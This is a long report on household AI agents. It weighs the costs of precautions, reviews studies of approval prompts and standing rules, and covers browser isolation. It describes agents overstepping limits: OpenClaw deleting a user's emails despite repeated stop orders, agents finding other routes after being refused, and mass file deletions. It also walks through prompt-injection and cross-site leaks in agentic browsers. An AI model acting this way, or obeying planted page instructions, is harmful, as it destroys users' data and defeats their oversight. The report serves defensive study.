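A small average loss can hide very large individual losses. The FBI received more than 5,100 reports between January and November 2025 of criminals taking over bank, payroll and health accounts, with losses above $262 million, according to The Star's *FBI warns of rapidly growing scam targeting everyday accounts* (2025). That averages about $51,000 per report, but only about $1.46 for each of Herley's 180 million users. People who lose little may not bother to report it, so the typical loss is probably smaller than $51,000. Ruth's $8,000 would still cover more than five months of rent, and she could reasonably pay more than her average loss to protect it, as people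 do when they buy insurance.

Herley's figures also include only money and hours, so they leave out lost privacy. Someone whose agent has leaked a diagnosis might spend no time cleaning up, because nothing can be done.

One user's carelessness may also harm other people. A thief who controls Ruth's mailbox has her sister's letters and can write to everyone in it under Ruth's name. Herley adds up costs across the whole population, so his total should include harm to the sister, but his phishing figures leave it out. Ruth may leave it out too if she considers only her own time and money, and her sister has no say in how Ruth sets up the agent.

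These objections are reasons to put a larger H into Herley's formula, so they weaken his conclusion for serious losses more than they weaken his method.

### Do people weigh the costs?

*Dancing Pigs or Externalities?* (Redmiles, Mazurek and Dickerson, 2018) tested whether people make security choices rationally. The researchers recruited American online workers to use a simulated bank account, holding up to $5 of real money, for five days. They told each participant the chance of being hacked (1%, 20% or 50%) and how much of that risk a login code sent by text message would remove (50% or 90%). Participants who were hacked lost everything in the account. The researchers then compared the value of the time spent on codes with the money a participant could expect to save.

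In the first round, 48% of the 125 players who finished made the better choice. In a second round, with 107 of the same people, 58% did. Players did best when the risk was highest (63% in the first round and 75% in the second) and worst when it was lowest (33% and 46%). The codes were never worth the time in the low-risk games, so about two thirds of those players protected themselves too much in the first round. This doesn't fit the picture of users as lazy, or Herley's picture of them as rational very well.

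Players mostly repeated their first decision in the second round, even though the risks had changed. If people treat agents the same way, the permissions they grant during setup may last for years. But the stakes were only $5, and the researchers told players the exact risk, which home users don't know.

They also estimated what login codes would do for 1,000 workers on the same platform, using invented but plausible risks of being hacked. If everyone used the codes, they would spend $275 worth of time a week to save $148. If only the workers who stood to gain used them, the cost would fall to $32 and the saving only to $128. A worker with $741 in the account who logged in once a week would benefit if the yearly chance of a hack was above 1.5%. Logging in daily would raise that threshold to 4.9%, or to 68% for people who also kept very little in the account. The same advice can therefore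 be worth following for some people but not others.

### The compliance budget

Precautions also compete with each other. In *The Compliance Budget*, Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008) interviewed 17 employees of two large companies about why they did or didn't follow security rules. The employees' decisions depended heavily on what they personally expected to gain or lose. The researchers concluded that people comply up to a point, after which their compliance declines. They called this limited willingness a compliance budget and urged companies to use it where compliance matters most. *Comply or die is dead*, a later analysis of interviews with 126 employees, also found that people broke rules partly because security conflicted with getting work done.

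Herley compares users' effort to a village pasture that everyone overgrazes. Each adviser asks for only a little, and nobody keeps track of the total.

Suppose Ruth is willing to spend 15 minutes a week keeping her agent safe. If it asks her 40 questions a week and she spends 20 seconds on each, that takes more than 13 minutes. She then has less than two minutes to check her card statement, where she would find a purchase she never wanted. She might do better with fewer questions, even if each one is sensible.

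The comparison with employees is limited. Ruth might be willing to put less effort into security than they are, because she has no employer to punish her, or more, because the money is her own.

### What people have adopted

In *No one Can Hack My Mind* (2015), Ion, Reeder and Consolvo asked 231 security experts and 294 non-experts what they did to stay safe online. Experts most often mentioned installing updates, using two-factor login (a password plus a second proof, such as a code) and using a password manager. Non-experts mentioned using antivirus software, visiting only websites they knew and changing passwords often.

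*Replication* (Ortloff, Tang and colleagues, 2025) repeated the survey with 990 American non-experts and 75 security experts, most of them from outside the US. Nearly all respondents said they now use two-factor login, which was once mainly an expert habit.

| Reported habit | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Two-factor login on at least one account | 93% | 99% |
| An authenticator app on at least one account | 58% | 95% |
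| A password manager for all accounts | 25% | 52% |
| No password manager | 44% | 9% |
| Antivirus software | 73% | 33% |
| Checking app permissions often or sometimes | 74% | 71% |

Using two-factor login on at least one account is a low bar, and that account's provider may have required it. Ortloff and colleagues suggest that easier products and compulsory use may both have helped two-factor login spread, though they didn't test this. They also warn that compulsory measures can tire people out.

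Password managers have done less well, although experts have recommended them for a decade. The experts rated that advice 4.33 out of 5, but the non-experts rated their likelihood of following it at 3.72, one of the lowest scores in the survey. A password manager is usually optional and takes some learning, and its owner never sees the break-ins it prevented. The same is true of a second mailbox for an agent. If it is adopted no faster than password managers were, a large share of users will still lack one in ten years.

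The figure for app permissions is more hopeful. If three quarters of people really do check what their apps can access, at least sometimes, they already have the habit they need for reviewing what an agent can access.

### 374 things to do

People who look for security advice find far too much of it. *A Comprehensive Quality Evaluation of Security and Privacy Advice on the Web* (Redmiles, Warford and colleagues, 2020) identified 374 distinct pieces of advice for ordinary users in 1,264 online documents about security and privacy. US government websites alone offered 205. In the same study, 1,586 members of the public judged how easy the advice was to follow or understand, and 41 security professionals judged whether it worked.

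Little of the advice was plainly bad. The professionals considered 89% of it effective, and the public rated only 49 of the 374 pieces as very hard to follow in some respect. But both groups had trouble prioritizing it. The professionals placed 118 pieces among the top five things they would recommend, and the public placed 146 among the top three they should try. The two groups' priorities had almost nothing in common.

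Some of this disagreement comes from the method. Each professional rated 38 pieces of advice on average and never had to rank the whole list, so 41 people could easily produce far more than five favorites. But users get advice similarly, a few tips at a time from different advisers who each call theirs essential.

The professionals could also be out of date. They judged it harmful to change passwords only after a compromise, although NIST, the US standards agency, had already dropped the old rule about changing them regularly.

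Advice about separation got mixed reviews. The professionals agreed that banking on a separate computer helps, and their median guess was that it cuts risk by about a third, but it was among the 49 pieces of advice that the public found hardest. The professionals unanimously dismissed opening a credit card for online use only. This is weak evidence against Ruth's capped card, because only three professionals rated each piece of advice, and the advice they saw didn't mention a spending limit, which is what protects Ruth.

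### Current advice about agents

Advice about agents is starting to accumulate in the same way. Public bodies such as the Australian Signals Directorate and the Cyber Security Centre for the Isle of Man address individuals directly. Collins reported that Bank of America has told its customers what not to share. CBS News interviewed Andrew Lee, founder of the agent company Tasklet, about shopping. *AI agents could make banking easier, but experts warn of new risks* (Barrett and Olinger, 2026) relayed experts' warnings about agents that move money. Fox News (2025) ended an article about AI browsers with a tip for readers.

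A useful test for such advice is whether a person can tell when they have followed it.

| Adviser | Advice | Can a person tell when they have followed it? |
|---|---|---|
| Bank of America, in Collins | Stop sharing banking passwords with agents | Yes |
| Andrew Lee, in CBS News | Don't use agents for shopping yet | Yes |
| Cyber Security Centre for the Isle of Man | Treat AI as riskier with credentials, finances or identity documents | Mostly, though "finances" could include a grocery budget |
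| Australian Signals Directorate | Keep to low-risk tasks, limit access, and review, approve and monitor actions | For access, yes; monitoring never ends |
| Experts in Barrett and Olinger | Have safeguards, limits and oversight | Not until someone names a limit |
| Fox News | Stay alert and demand stronger guardrails | No |

The sources disagree most clearly about whether to let agents spend money. Lee says agents are perfectly able to shop but hard to trust, and he prefers to control his own spending. The experts in Barrett and Olinger want limits and oversight, which suggests that people can let agents handle money if they are careful. The Australian advice could support either view, depending on whether a $30 grocery order counts as low risk.

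They may disagree because they have different purchases in mind. A capped card makes a grocery order a small risk, but it doesn't protect someone who has given the agent their main card. Bank of America's advice avoids this disagreement because customers can follow it whatever they think about shopping. They also only have to remove the password from the agent's settings and choose a new one at the bank.

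"Stay alert" is the sort of advice Herley objected to, because it takes effort every day and nobody can finish it. If Ruth valued her time at $20 an hour, staying alert for one minute a day would take about $122 worth of her time a year. People noticed few of the attacks in Li and colleagues' experiment, so she would probably get little in return.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre gives more definite advice, but for organizations. It recommends starting with small trials that have clearly defined tasks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*. DIGIT reports that the centre also advises against relying on prompting alone and recommends running agents in isolated environments and matching human oversight to the possible consequences. A household has no team to monitor an agent in real time, but it can follow the advice on prompting by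 not connecting a savings account to the agent, instead of typing "never touch my savings" into the chat.

### When Ruth's precautions pay for themselves

Ruth can't say how likely she is to lose her money through an agent. But she can turn Herley's rule around and ask how likely the loss would have to be for her precautions to pay. Suppose the full plan takes two hours to set up and ten minutes a week to maintain, and she values her time at $20 an hour:

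- Time in the first year: 2 hours + (52 × 10 minutes) = 10 hours 40 minutes
- Cost: about $213
- Reduction in the possible loss: $8,000 − $200 = $7,800
- Break-even chance: $213 ÷ $7,800 = about 2.7% a year, or 1 in 37

The plan is worth her time if she thinks the yearly chance of losing everything is higher than 1 in 37. This assumes that separation makes the loss smaller but not less likely, and that whoever misuses the agent takes everything the agent can access.

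The answer changes a great deal if the bank repays some of the loss or if she chooses a quicker precaution. In the table's last two rows, she spends five minutes giving the agent a card with a $200 limit instead of her debit card.

| Situation | Cost | Loss avoided | Break-even chance per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full plan, first year, no refund | $213 | $7,800 | 2.7% |
| Full plan, later years, no refund | $173 | $7,800 | 2.2% |
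| Full plan, even odds of a complete refund | $213 | $3,900 on average | 5.5% |
| Full plan, bank refunds 90% of any loss | $213 | $780 | 27% |
| Full plan, bank refunds all but $50 of any loss | $213 | $0 | Never, on money alone |
| Capped card only, no refund | $1.67 | $7,800 | 0.02% |
| Capped card only, bank refunds 90% of any loss | $1.67 | $780 | 0.2% |

The $50 is the most that US customers can lose, according to Herley, on an unauthorized transfer they report within two days. A later section covers the harder question of whether a payment by a customer's own agent counts as unauthorized. If Ruth were sure of a refund of anything above $50, she would have no financial reason to spend ten minutes a week on separation.

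If agents emptied accounts as often as phishing caught people in Herley's figures, 0.37% a year, the full plan would save Ruth about $29 a year on average and cost her $213. The card would save her the same $29 and cost $1.67. Nobody knows whether the rate for agents is close to that, but it would have to be nearly twenty times lower before the card stopped being worth the five minutes it takes.

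The table overstates the card's value because it assumes that every loss happens through purchases. If the agent can also read Ruth's main mailbox, an attacker may be able to reset her bank password and bypass the card. If half the risk comes by that route, the card still breaks even at only about 0.04%. The rest of the plan costs another $212 and protects only against the mailbox route, so it is worthwhile only if the total chance of losing the $8,000 is above about 5.4%. She should therefore get the card first and decide about the second mailbox separately.

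Money may not be the main consideration for the mailbox. If Ruth would pay $2,000 to keep a stranger from reading her family's letters, and the same attack would expose them, the break-even chance for the full plan falls from 2.7% to 2.2%. It would fall further if she counted what her sister would pay. But the $213 doesn't include the hours she spends on emails the agent could have handled, and counting those would raise the break-even chance.

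## Do approval prompts and personal rules stop unwanted actions?

A spending cap limits what Ruth's agent can buy, but not which emails it sends. For that she depends on approval prompts and standing rules, and phones have had versions of both for years. Felt and colleagues studied Android's permission screens in 2012. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, summarize such studies as finding that users' attention and understanding were limited. Research on security warnings also found that people pay less attention to a warning the more often they see it, an effect called habituation.

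A phone app asks for a few permissions, such as access to the user's location. An agent can ask for approval at each step of a task, so its prompts can be more specific but also far more numerous. The older findings are a warning about agents, but they don't measure how well agents' prompts work.

### A simulated day with 18 actions

The most direct test with ordinary users is *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, by Ting Yan. In August 2026, Yan recruited Americans through a paid testing site, excluded anyone who worked in the software industry, and analyzed the results of 113 people. Each person supervised the same simulated agent for a day as it sorted the inbox and calendar in the morning, arranged a trip to the airport in the afternoon, and tidied up the travel plans in the evening.

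The agent attempted 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the day's goals, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, such as reading the user's bank transactions to help with a travel budget. No attacker was involved. Yan divided the participants among three designs:

- 34 people allowed or denied every action.
- 44 people had an automatic reviewer. A language model let eight actions run and passed the other ten to the user, including all seven cases of overreach.
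- 35 people first set four standing rules, for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. For each they chose "do it automatically," "ask me first" or "never." Five actions fell outside these categories and ran without a prompt.

| | Approve every action | Automatic reviewer | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
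| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Time per person, including setup | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

Yan found that standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approving every action did (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1), after adjusting for the actions and their order. With standing rules, about 1.4 more cases of overreach per person got through in a single day. Most necessary actions went ahead in all three groups.

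The rules did so little because most of them left the decision to a later prompt. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, and 16 of the 35 people chose it for all four of theirs. Of the other 26 rules, 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow." Participants faced 245 attempts at overreach in total. Their "never" rules blocked 31, their "allow" rules let 15 through, and the remaining 199 triggered prompts. Participants approved 133 of those, which made up most of the 148 attempts that went through.

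The next table gives the share of prompts that people approved for each case of overreach. The last column covers only the 23 to 31 people whose rule was "ask."

| Overreach | Approve every action | Automatic reviewer | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
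| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Post publicly about the trip | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| All seven | 40% | 46% | 67% |

### Why "ask" protected so little

The clearest case is private information, which the agent never needed for the day's goals. A "never" rule would have blocked two cases of overreach without interfering with those goals. Ten people chose that rule, but 23 chose "ask," and most of those 23 then let the agent read the bank records and the messages. "Ask" was a reasonable choice because they couldn't know in advance what the agent would need, but it postponed the decision to a moment when they were more likely to say yes.

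Some people approved actions they had earlier said should never happen. Before the day began, everyone answered eight questions about what an assistant should do on its own. In the standing-rules group, 56 of the later prompts concerned overreach that the same person had ruled out. They approved 24 of the 56, and 17 of the 35 people approved at least one. Yan can't say why. The wording may have contributed. The early question described an assistant looking through financial accounts "which you didn't ask it to open," while the prompt described the action as reading recent bank transactions. A prompt that reminded people they hadn't asked for the action might get more refusals, but nobody has tested that.

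Fatigue is a less likely explanation. The whole session took about 11 minutes, and people who had to approve each action were selective, allowing 94% of the necessary actions but only 40% of the overreach. The number of prompts doesn't explain the difference either, since people with the automatic reviewer saw about as many as people with standing rules and approved less. The strictest people had set "never" and so dropped out of the last column, but that isn't enough to explain the difference. Counting their blocked actions, 60% of all overreach still went through under standing rules, compared with 40% when people approved each action.

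The automatic reviewer flagged ten actions for approval, including all seven cases of overreach, and people then approved almost half of those seven. If it had refused all ten actions instead of asking, it would have blocked the overreach, but also two harmless deletions and the ride to the airport, so the user might have missed the flight.

Participants in all three groups gave high ratings for how in control they felt, and the ratings did not differ reliably between groups, even though one group let through 50% more overreach than another. Feeling in control of an agent because it keeps asking for approval is therefore weak evidence that the user is stopping unwanted actions.

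Standing rules saved some effort. People who set them spent about 31 seconds doing so and another 98 on prompts, compared with 142 seconds for people who approved everything. The total difference of 13 seconds was too small to be reliable in one day, but Yan expects the savings to add up because people set the rules only once. After that, saving 44 seconds a day on prompts would come to about four and a half hours a year. These users would save time but have weaker protection, which most people don't intend when they set a rule.

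### How much weight the experiment can bear

The lounge pass in the experiment cost participants nothing, and the private messages were not theirs. People might refuse more often when their own money is at stake, or less often after six uneventful months with the same agent. The experiment simulated only one day, so it can't show either effect.

Yan counted any action the task did not require as "overreach," but people often welcome help they didn't ask for. Almost everyone approved the call to the airport, and a human assistant who made it would probably be thanked. At the end, participants could mark each completed action as "Fine with it" or "Not what I wanted," but Yan does not report their answers, so we don't know how many actions people didn't want. Even without the airport call, people with an "ask" rule still approved more prompts than people who decided everything by hand (61% versus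 32% for the other six actions).

Yan first assigned people to the three designs at random, then added participants only to the standing-rules group because it had too few. As a result, more than half of that group was not randomly assigned. Among the original 94 participants, the difference was even larger, at 25 percentage points, but only 16 of them had standing rules. The evidence from the comparison with the automatic reviewer is weaker still. Standing rules blocked 14.5 percentage points less overreach than the reviewer did, but this difference was not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons Yan made.

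Yan designed the study and wrote it up alone, with no outside ethics review. However, Yan registered the main analyses in advance, which leaves less room for picking a favorable result, and the finding contradicts the hope behind the design. It is reasonable to believe that broad rules with an "ask" option protect people less than they appear to. Finding out whether they are worse than approving everything would take another experiment, preferably with people's own accounts.

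### Programmers and approval fatigue

Yan's participants answered at most 18 prompts. People who write software with agents can face hundreds in one session, so their experience shows what happens when prompts are numerous. But they know more than ordinary users about what a command does, and their agents mostly handle program files, so the figures below don't apply directly to someone like Ruth.

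Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115 more, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Fewer than half (47.7%) said they read permission requests carefully. A third said they skim, and a fifth said they approve by default. A third also said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said the prompts defeat the purpose of working faster, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something."

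This is approval fatigue, the habit of allowing requests without considering them because there are too many. According to a figure cited by Salerno and colleagues, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, approve 93% of its prompts. That rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most of the requests may be fine. The interviews are better evidence, though people are likely to describe their own habits too favorably.

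Three quarters of the practitioners said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and almost two thirds said the same of unexpected requests. Nearly all were more willing to let an agent read than take other actions. More than half (58.9%) said they would never give an agent access to email or other personal information, access that a household agent needs for its most popular jobs.

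*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) covers 290 public reports, dated February 2024 to March 2026, in which programming agents damaged, deleted or leaked files or had a flaw that would let them. In 105 of the reports, the user's review was part of the problem. In 80 of these, the user had switched to a mode that approves everything, and in 31, the prompt did not tell the user what would happen. For example, a request to run a program called "setup" looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the program contains.

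The reports come from people who had something to complain about, so they can't show how often agents destroy files, but they do show how severe the losses can be. Among the cases where Zhong and colleagues could tell whether the user recovered the data, 40% involved a loss that nobody could fully repair. In one case, a user turned off deletion protection so that the agent could remove some duplicates, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

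An agent that is refused permission may try another way to do the same thing. One of Salerno's interviewees turned down several requests from an agent that was supposed to ask first. Eventually it stopped asking and used another method, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether that method stayed within the limits. Zhong and colleagues found many similar reports, in which the software blocked one way of reading or deleting a file and the agent used another. A refusal usually covers only the requested action, not the purpose behind it. If Ruth refuses to let her agent attach her passport scan, it may type the passport number into the email instead.

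### "Don't action until I tell you to"

Summer Yue works on safety and alignment in Meta's superintelligence team, so she knows more about agents than most people who use them. In February 2026 she gave OpenClaw, the open-source agent that the Virginia Tech students tried, access to her real inbox. Goldman (2026) reported in Fortune that it had handled a small test inbox well for weeks. She told it to suggest what it would archive or delete, but "don't action until I tell you to," as quoted by Willison.

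The agent began deleting emails. Within about three minutes, Yue asked it from her phone what it was doing and told it three times to stop, the last time in capitals. It kept going, so she ran to the computer "like I was defusing a bomb" and ended the agent's programs by hand, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*.

Yue blamed the size of the real inbox. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at a time, so when a session gets too long, the agent's software replaces the earlier part with a summary, a step known as compaction. The summary left out her instruction, so the model continued the job without it. Zhong and colleagues found the same cause in 28 of their reports and noted that a better model alone can't solve the problem, because the instruction is no longer there to follow. In 38 reports, including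 some of the same ones, the agent ignored an instruction, sometimes after acknowledging it.

Yue's typed instruction was a request, one sentence among thousands that the model took into account, and nothing outside the model checked whether it complied. An enforced limit does not depend on the model's compliance. If her access grant had let the agent read and label mail but not delete it, the email company's server would have refused every deletion, even with her instruction missing. An approval setting is also an enforced limit if the agent's software holds each deletion until the user taps a button. Yue's messages telling the agent to stop were requests too, but she could probably have stopped it from her phone by revoking its access on the email account's security page.

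"Always check with me before you delete anything" is an instruction when typed into the chat, but the same choice in the agent's permission settings is usually a limit. The earlier trouble with Claude's "Needs approval" label shows that the setting is worth testing, for example by asking the agent to delete a worthless email. If a prompt with buttons appears, the software is probably doing the checking. If the agent only writes "Shall I go ahead?" in the conversation, the user is relying on the model to check each time.

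The case also shows that a trial run can prove little. According to Futurism's *Safety Last*, Yue called it a "rookie mistake" and said she had grown overconfident because the test inbox had gone so well. In a trial week with a mailbox of newsletters, Ruth wouldn't see a failure that appears only when the mailbox holds ten years of mail.

### Narrower rules

The broad rules in Yan's experiment were part of the trouble. One rule covered all spending, so "never" would have blocked the ride to the airport and "allow" would have let the agent buy the lounge pass. That made "ask" hard to avoid. A rule for a particular recipient, folder or amount might be easier to commit to.

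In *Options, Not Clicks*, Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026) built ConLeash, a system that offers such rules at the moment of the prompt. When an agent wants to search a folder, the user can allow only this search, all searches in this folder, or searches somewhat more widely. The system then prompts the user again only if the agent goes beyond the chosen boundary. An ordinary "Always allow" has no such boundary. They replayed 50 working sessions from six software developers, in which the agents went beyond the developers' earlier consent 291 times. ConLeash flagged 278 of these, while the usual permission system would have flagged none after a first "Always allow."

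The team then tried ConLeash on 16 people who already used agents, recruited through university departments and LinkedIn. Only three of the 16 said they normally read prompts carefully, and 13 said they used "Always allow" to make the prompts go away. With ConLeash, they chose a lasting permission in 46.3% of their decisions, compared with 13.3% when the only lasting option covered the whole tool. So people seem willing to make rules if they are narrow enough. The system let 41.9% of the agents' actions through based on earlier answers.

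Participants could also type prohibitions in their own words, such as never sending a certain tax form to anyone. ConLeash enforced 45 of these 48 prohibitions. One of the three failures was "don't touch my photos," which was too vague to translate. The system also can't express a permission that lasts only for today, which many household jobs require.

The people who built the system ran this small test on atypical users. It measured how often people chose lasting permissions, not whether they chose good ones. Someone who used to click "Always allow" to get rid of prompts could pick the widest boundary for the same reason.

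### Predicting the user's answer

Software could also learn a person's preferences and answer most prompts for them. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 205 American adults recruited online which pieces of personal data an imaginary assistant could share with various services. The participants were ordinary adults, but the questions covered only data sharing, so the results don't show how well anyone could predict answers about spending or deleting.

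A quarter of the permission questions asked for data that the task didn't need, and the researchers warned people that this might happen. Almost everyone (97%) agreed to share something unnecessary at least once. People shared unnecessary data about 78% of the time when they mistakenly thought the task needed it, and more than a third of the time even when they had correctly judged that it didn't. They were more careful with the most sensitive items, and often refused to give a Social Security number even when the task required it.

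The researchers then built a model to predict the firm answers, "always share" and "never share," from each person's earlier answers and those of similar people. It was right 85.1% of the time, about 16 points better than always guessing "always share," which made up 69% of the answers. Without any of a person's earlier answers, the model was right 66.9% of the time, slightly worse than always guessing "always share." With a few earlier answers, its accuracy rose to 77.7%.

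The model's most serious error was predicting consent when a person had said "never share," which it did 15.2% of the time in those cases. At that rate, if someone would refuse 20 requests in a month, about three of them would go through. Wu and colleagues raised the accuracy to 94.4% by having the model answer only when it was confident, but it then answered only about a quarter of requests and left the rest to the user.

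A model that predicted people's answers perfectly would also repeat their mistakes. If trained on Yan's participants, it would learn to let agents read bank records. Salerno and colleagues argue that programmers may keep approving requests because they are tired or facing a deadline, so their approvals are poor evidence of what they will want next time. Prediction seems safest where it can only add caution, for instance by asking the user about an action they would normally refuse.

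### Prompts worth an interruption

A prompt is most useful when the action is hard to undo and the user knows something the agent doesn't. It has to show what will really happen, and Salerno and colleagues suggest it should also show whether the user can reverse the action.

If an action is easy to undo, it makes more sense to let the agent go ahead and check the result afterward. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds an agent's changes until the user accepts them. It requires advance approval only for sensitive access, because an agent's reading of a secret can't be undone. In eight of 11 tasks with hidden damage, the agents noticed and reversed it. In the other three, the changes were still waiting for the user's decision. On 112 routine tasks, the agents succeeded as often as before, with fewer interruptions. Ordinary users can't easily install this system, but the trash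 folder, email drafts and the version history of online documents are simpler versions of it. These help only if the agent can't empty the trash or erase the history.

Applied to the 18 actions in Yan's experiment, this would leave four prompts.

| Actions | Number | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Look things up, write notes, update the calendar | 5 | Let them run |
| Remove a promotional email and a duplicate file | 2 | Let them run, but only into the trash |
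| Message the dinner host, the roommate and a colleague | 3 | Allow for these recipients |
| Read bank records or private messages, delete permanently, post publicly | 4 | Never, unless the user asks for it |
| Book the ride, buy insurance or a lounge pass, call the airport | 4 | Ask |

If people answered those four prompts as they did when they approved everything by hand, about 1.6 cases of overreach per person would go through instead of 2.8, and the harmless airport call would account for more than half of the 1.6. With the more generous answers of the standing-rules group, the number would fall from 4.2 to 2.2. Nobody has tried this, and it is easier to sort actions after seeing the whole list than before the day starts. Current products also often can't limit a permission to three recipients. Without that limit, the messages would need prompts too, making seven prompts in total.

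The prompts about money are worth keeping even with a capped card. A $40 limit would cover the $35 ride and then block both extras. But if the agent bought the $12 insurance first, only $28 would be left, too little for the ride.

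## Where separation holds and where it leaks

Ruth's bank enforces her card limit, so it works whether or not she reads a prompt. Web browsers enforce a similar limit between websites. It has protected people for decades even if they didn't know about it, but an agent inside the browser can undo it.

### One website can't read another

This limit is called the same-origin policy, and an origin is roughly one website. If Ruth's brother Paul has his bank open in one tab and a malicious page in another, the browser stops the malicious page from reading his balance or pressing buttons on the bank's site. Paul can visit a dubious website without first logging out of his bank. The policy also applies when one page contains another. If a news site shows an advertisement in a frame that loads from the advertiser's site, the advertisement can't read the page around it.

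An agent may need to read several sites at once to be useful. If Paul asks whether his deposit has arrived and what his landlord wrote about it, the agent has to combine a bank page with an email. But if the malicious page contains a planted instruction to copy his balance into a form there, the agent may obey. The policy would have nothing to block, because the agent moved the information and the page itself never accessed the bank's site.

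In *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) tested seven agentic browsers in January and February 2026. They built simple websites, some showing which animals a person named Alice liked, and asked each agent to summarize pages, recall other tabs and fill in boxes.

| Browser and agent | Read a frame from another site | Read a tab from another site | Typed into a page when asked |
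|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas, Agent Mode | Yes | No | Yes |
| ChatGPT Atlas, ordinary mode | No | Only through chat memory | After switching to Agent Mode |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | With permission | Yes |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | No | Yes, except passwords |
| Edge with Copilot | No | Yes | No |
| Brave Leo | No | With permission | No |
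| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No |

Every agent saw pages as the signed-in user sees them. Claude and Atlas's Agent Mode could also read a password the user had typed, although the screen showed it only as dots.

Theft requires an agent that can read another site's content and do something with it. Atlas's Agent Mode, Gemini, Claude and Comet could do both. In Agent Mode, Roesner and Kohlbrenner got a page to steal content from a frame inside it, and a frame to steal content from the page around it. Gemini, Claude and Comet refused the simple instruction the researchers tried, but a better-worded one might succeed. The researchers conclude that the same-origin policy in these browsers is only as strong as the agent's resistance to prompt injection.

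The researchers' test of whether agents would follow a page's instructions was easier than a real attack, because the user had asked the agent to follow them. OpenAI declined their report because it did not include a complete prompt injection attack. Many sensitive websites also block other sites from embedding them, so the more realistic danger is a malicious advertisement that reads the page around it. Even so, the researchers recommend that people avoid agentic browsers for now.

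Some leaks happen without a planted instruction. Near the end of the tests, Comet could list animals that Alice had named on several different sites, because it remembered earlier pages and conversations. A fake bank website could exploit this memory. The agent might recognize the fraud when it visits the site, but still give the fake site's phone number when the user later asks for the bank's number.

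### Attacks on working products

The security company Trail of Bits attacked several agentic browsers and described the results in *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities*, from January 2026. It does not name the products because their makers declined to coordinate on disclosure. The testers got agents to repeat false information, leak a conversation, and fetch personal details from another site where the user was logged in. They also got one to log the user in to an attacker's account with no visible sign, so that the user might enter private information there.

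In another test, researchers sent a malicious direct message to an Instagram account. When the account's owner asked the agent for a summary, the agent passed on contact names or bits of other messages. The attack stayed within one website, so even a perfect barrier between sites would not have stopped the agent from reading those names and messages. An agent confined to Instagram is still exposed to messages from anyone who can write to its user there.

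Trail of Bits wants developers to extend the same-origin policy to agents. The browser would keep a list of the sites whose content has entered a conversation:

- If the list is empty, the agent can contact any site.
- If it contains one site, the agent can contact only that site.
- If it contains more than one, the agent can contact none, because nobody can tell which site influenced what the agent wants to do.

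Under this rule, a malicious page could not send the agent to Paul's bank. But an agent comparing flights could not visit two airlines' websites in the same conversation, so Ruth would need a separate conversation for each airline and would have to compare the prices herself. She can imitate the rule today by using separate conversations with the agent's memory turned off, though nothing would enforce it.

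Several of the products changed during or after these tests. In late January 2026, Gemini gained the ability to type into pages, which it lacked in Roesner and Kohlbrenner's earlier experiments. Anthropic has since redesigned the side panel of Claude's browser extension, and OpenAI's dots use a remote browser, which starts without the user's logins.

Users can't tell from these changes whether a particular agent still reads across tabs. They can test it by opening a recipe in one tab and a weather forecast in another, then asking about the forecast from the recipe's tab. If the agent quotes the forecast, it can read across tabs. A refusal is weaker evidence, because the model might answer differently next time. The next section covers the makers' own defenses, which may also have improved.

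### Profiles, computer accounts and devices

A website usually recognizes a signed-in visitor by a cookie, a small piece of data stored in the browser. Browser profiles don't share cookies, so an agent in a new profile gets a login page even if the user is signed in on the main one. Trail of Bits recommends that developers isolate an agent's browsing in a similar way, but admits that this removes much of the convenience.

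The profile protects only the accounts that Ruth doesn't sign in to there. If she signs in to an airline and a shop in that profile, a page she visits might cause the agent to move information between them. Profiles also don't separate files. Both profiles normally save to the same Downloads folder. An agent that runs as a program on the computer, as OpenClaw does, may be able to open anything in Ruth's computer account, including the folders where the browser stores both profiles.

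The agent's account can also reconnect the profiles. Roesner and Kohlbrenner found that nearly all the agents saved conversations to the user's account with the provider. If Ruth signs in to the same ChatGPT account in both profiles, something she discussed in one may come up in the other. She should use the agent in only one profile or turn off its memory.

Stronger separation protects more of the computer, though each kind has its own gap.

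| Where the agent works | Logins in the main browser | Files on the main computer | Common way it leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate browser profile | Out of the agent's reach | Not separated | Syncing copies saved passwords into the new profile |
| Separate standard account on the computer | Out of reach | Mostly out of reach | Shared folders, or giving the agent an administrator's password |
| Separate device | Out of reach | Out of reach | Signing in to the usual cloud storage or browser account |
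| Provider's computer | Out of reach | Out of reach | Connecting the laptop or entering logins |

The difference between the first two rows and the third matters more if an attacker can take control of the browser. Trail of Bits found that many agentic browsers were weeks or months behind on security updates, which gives a malicious page a better chance of doing so. A profile does little against such an attack, because the hijacked browser has the same access to files as any other program Ruth runs. A standard computer account limits the damage unless the attacker also finds a flaw in the operating system. A separate device keeps the attacker away from the main computer's disk, although both machines may still share a home network.

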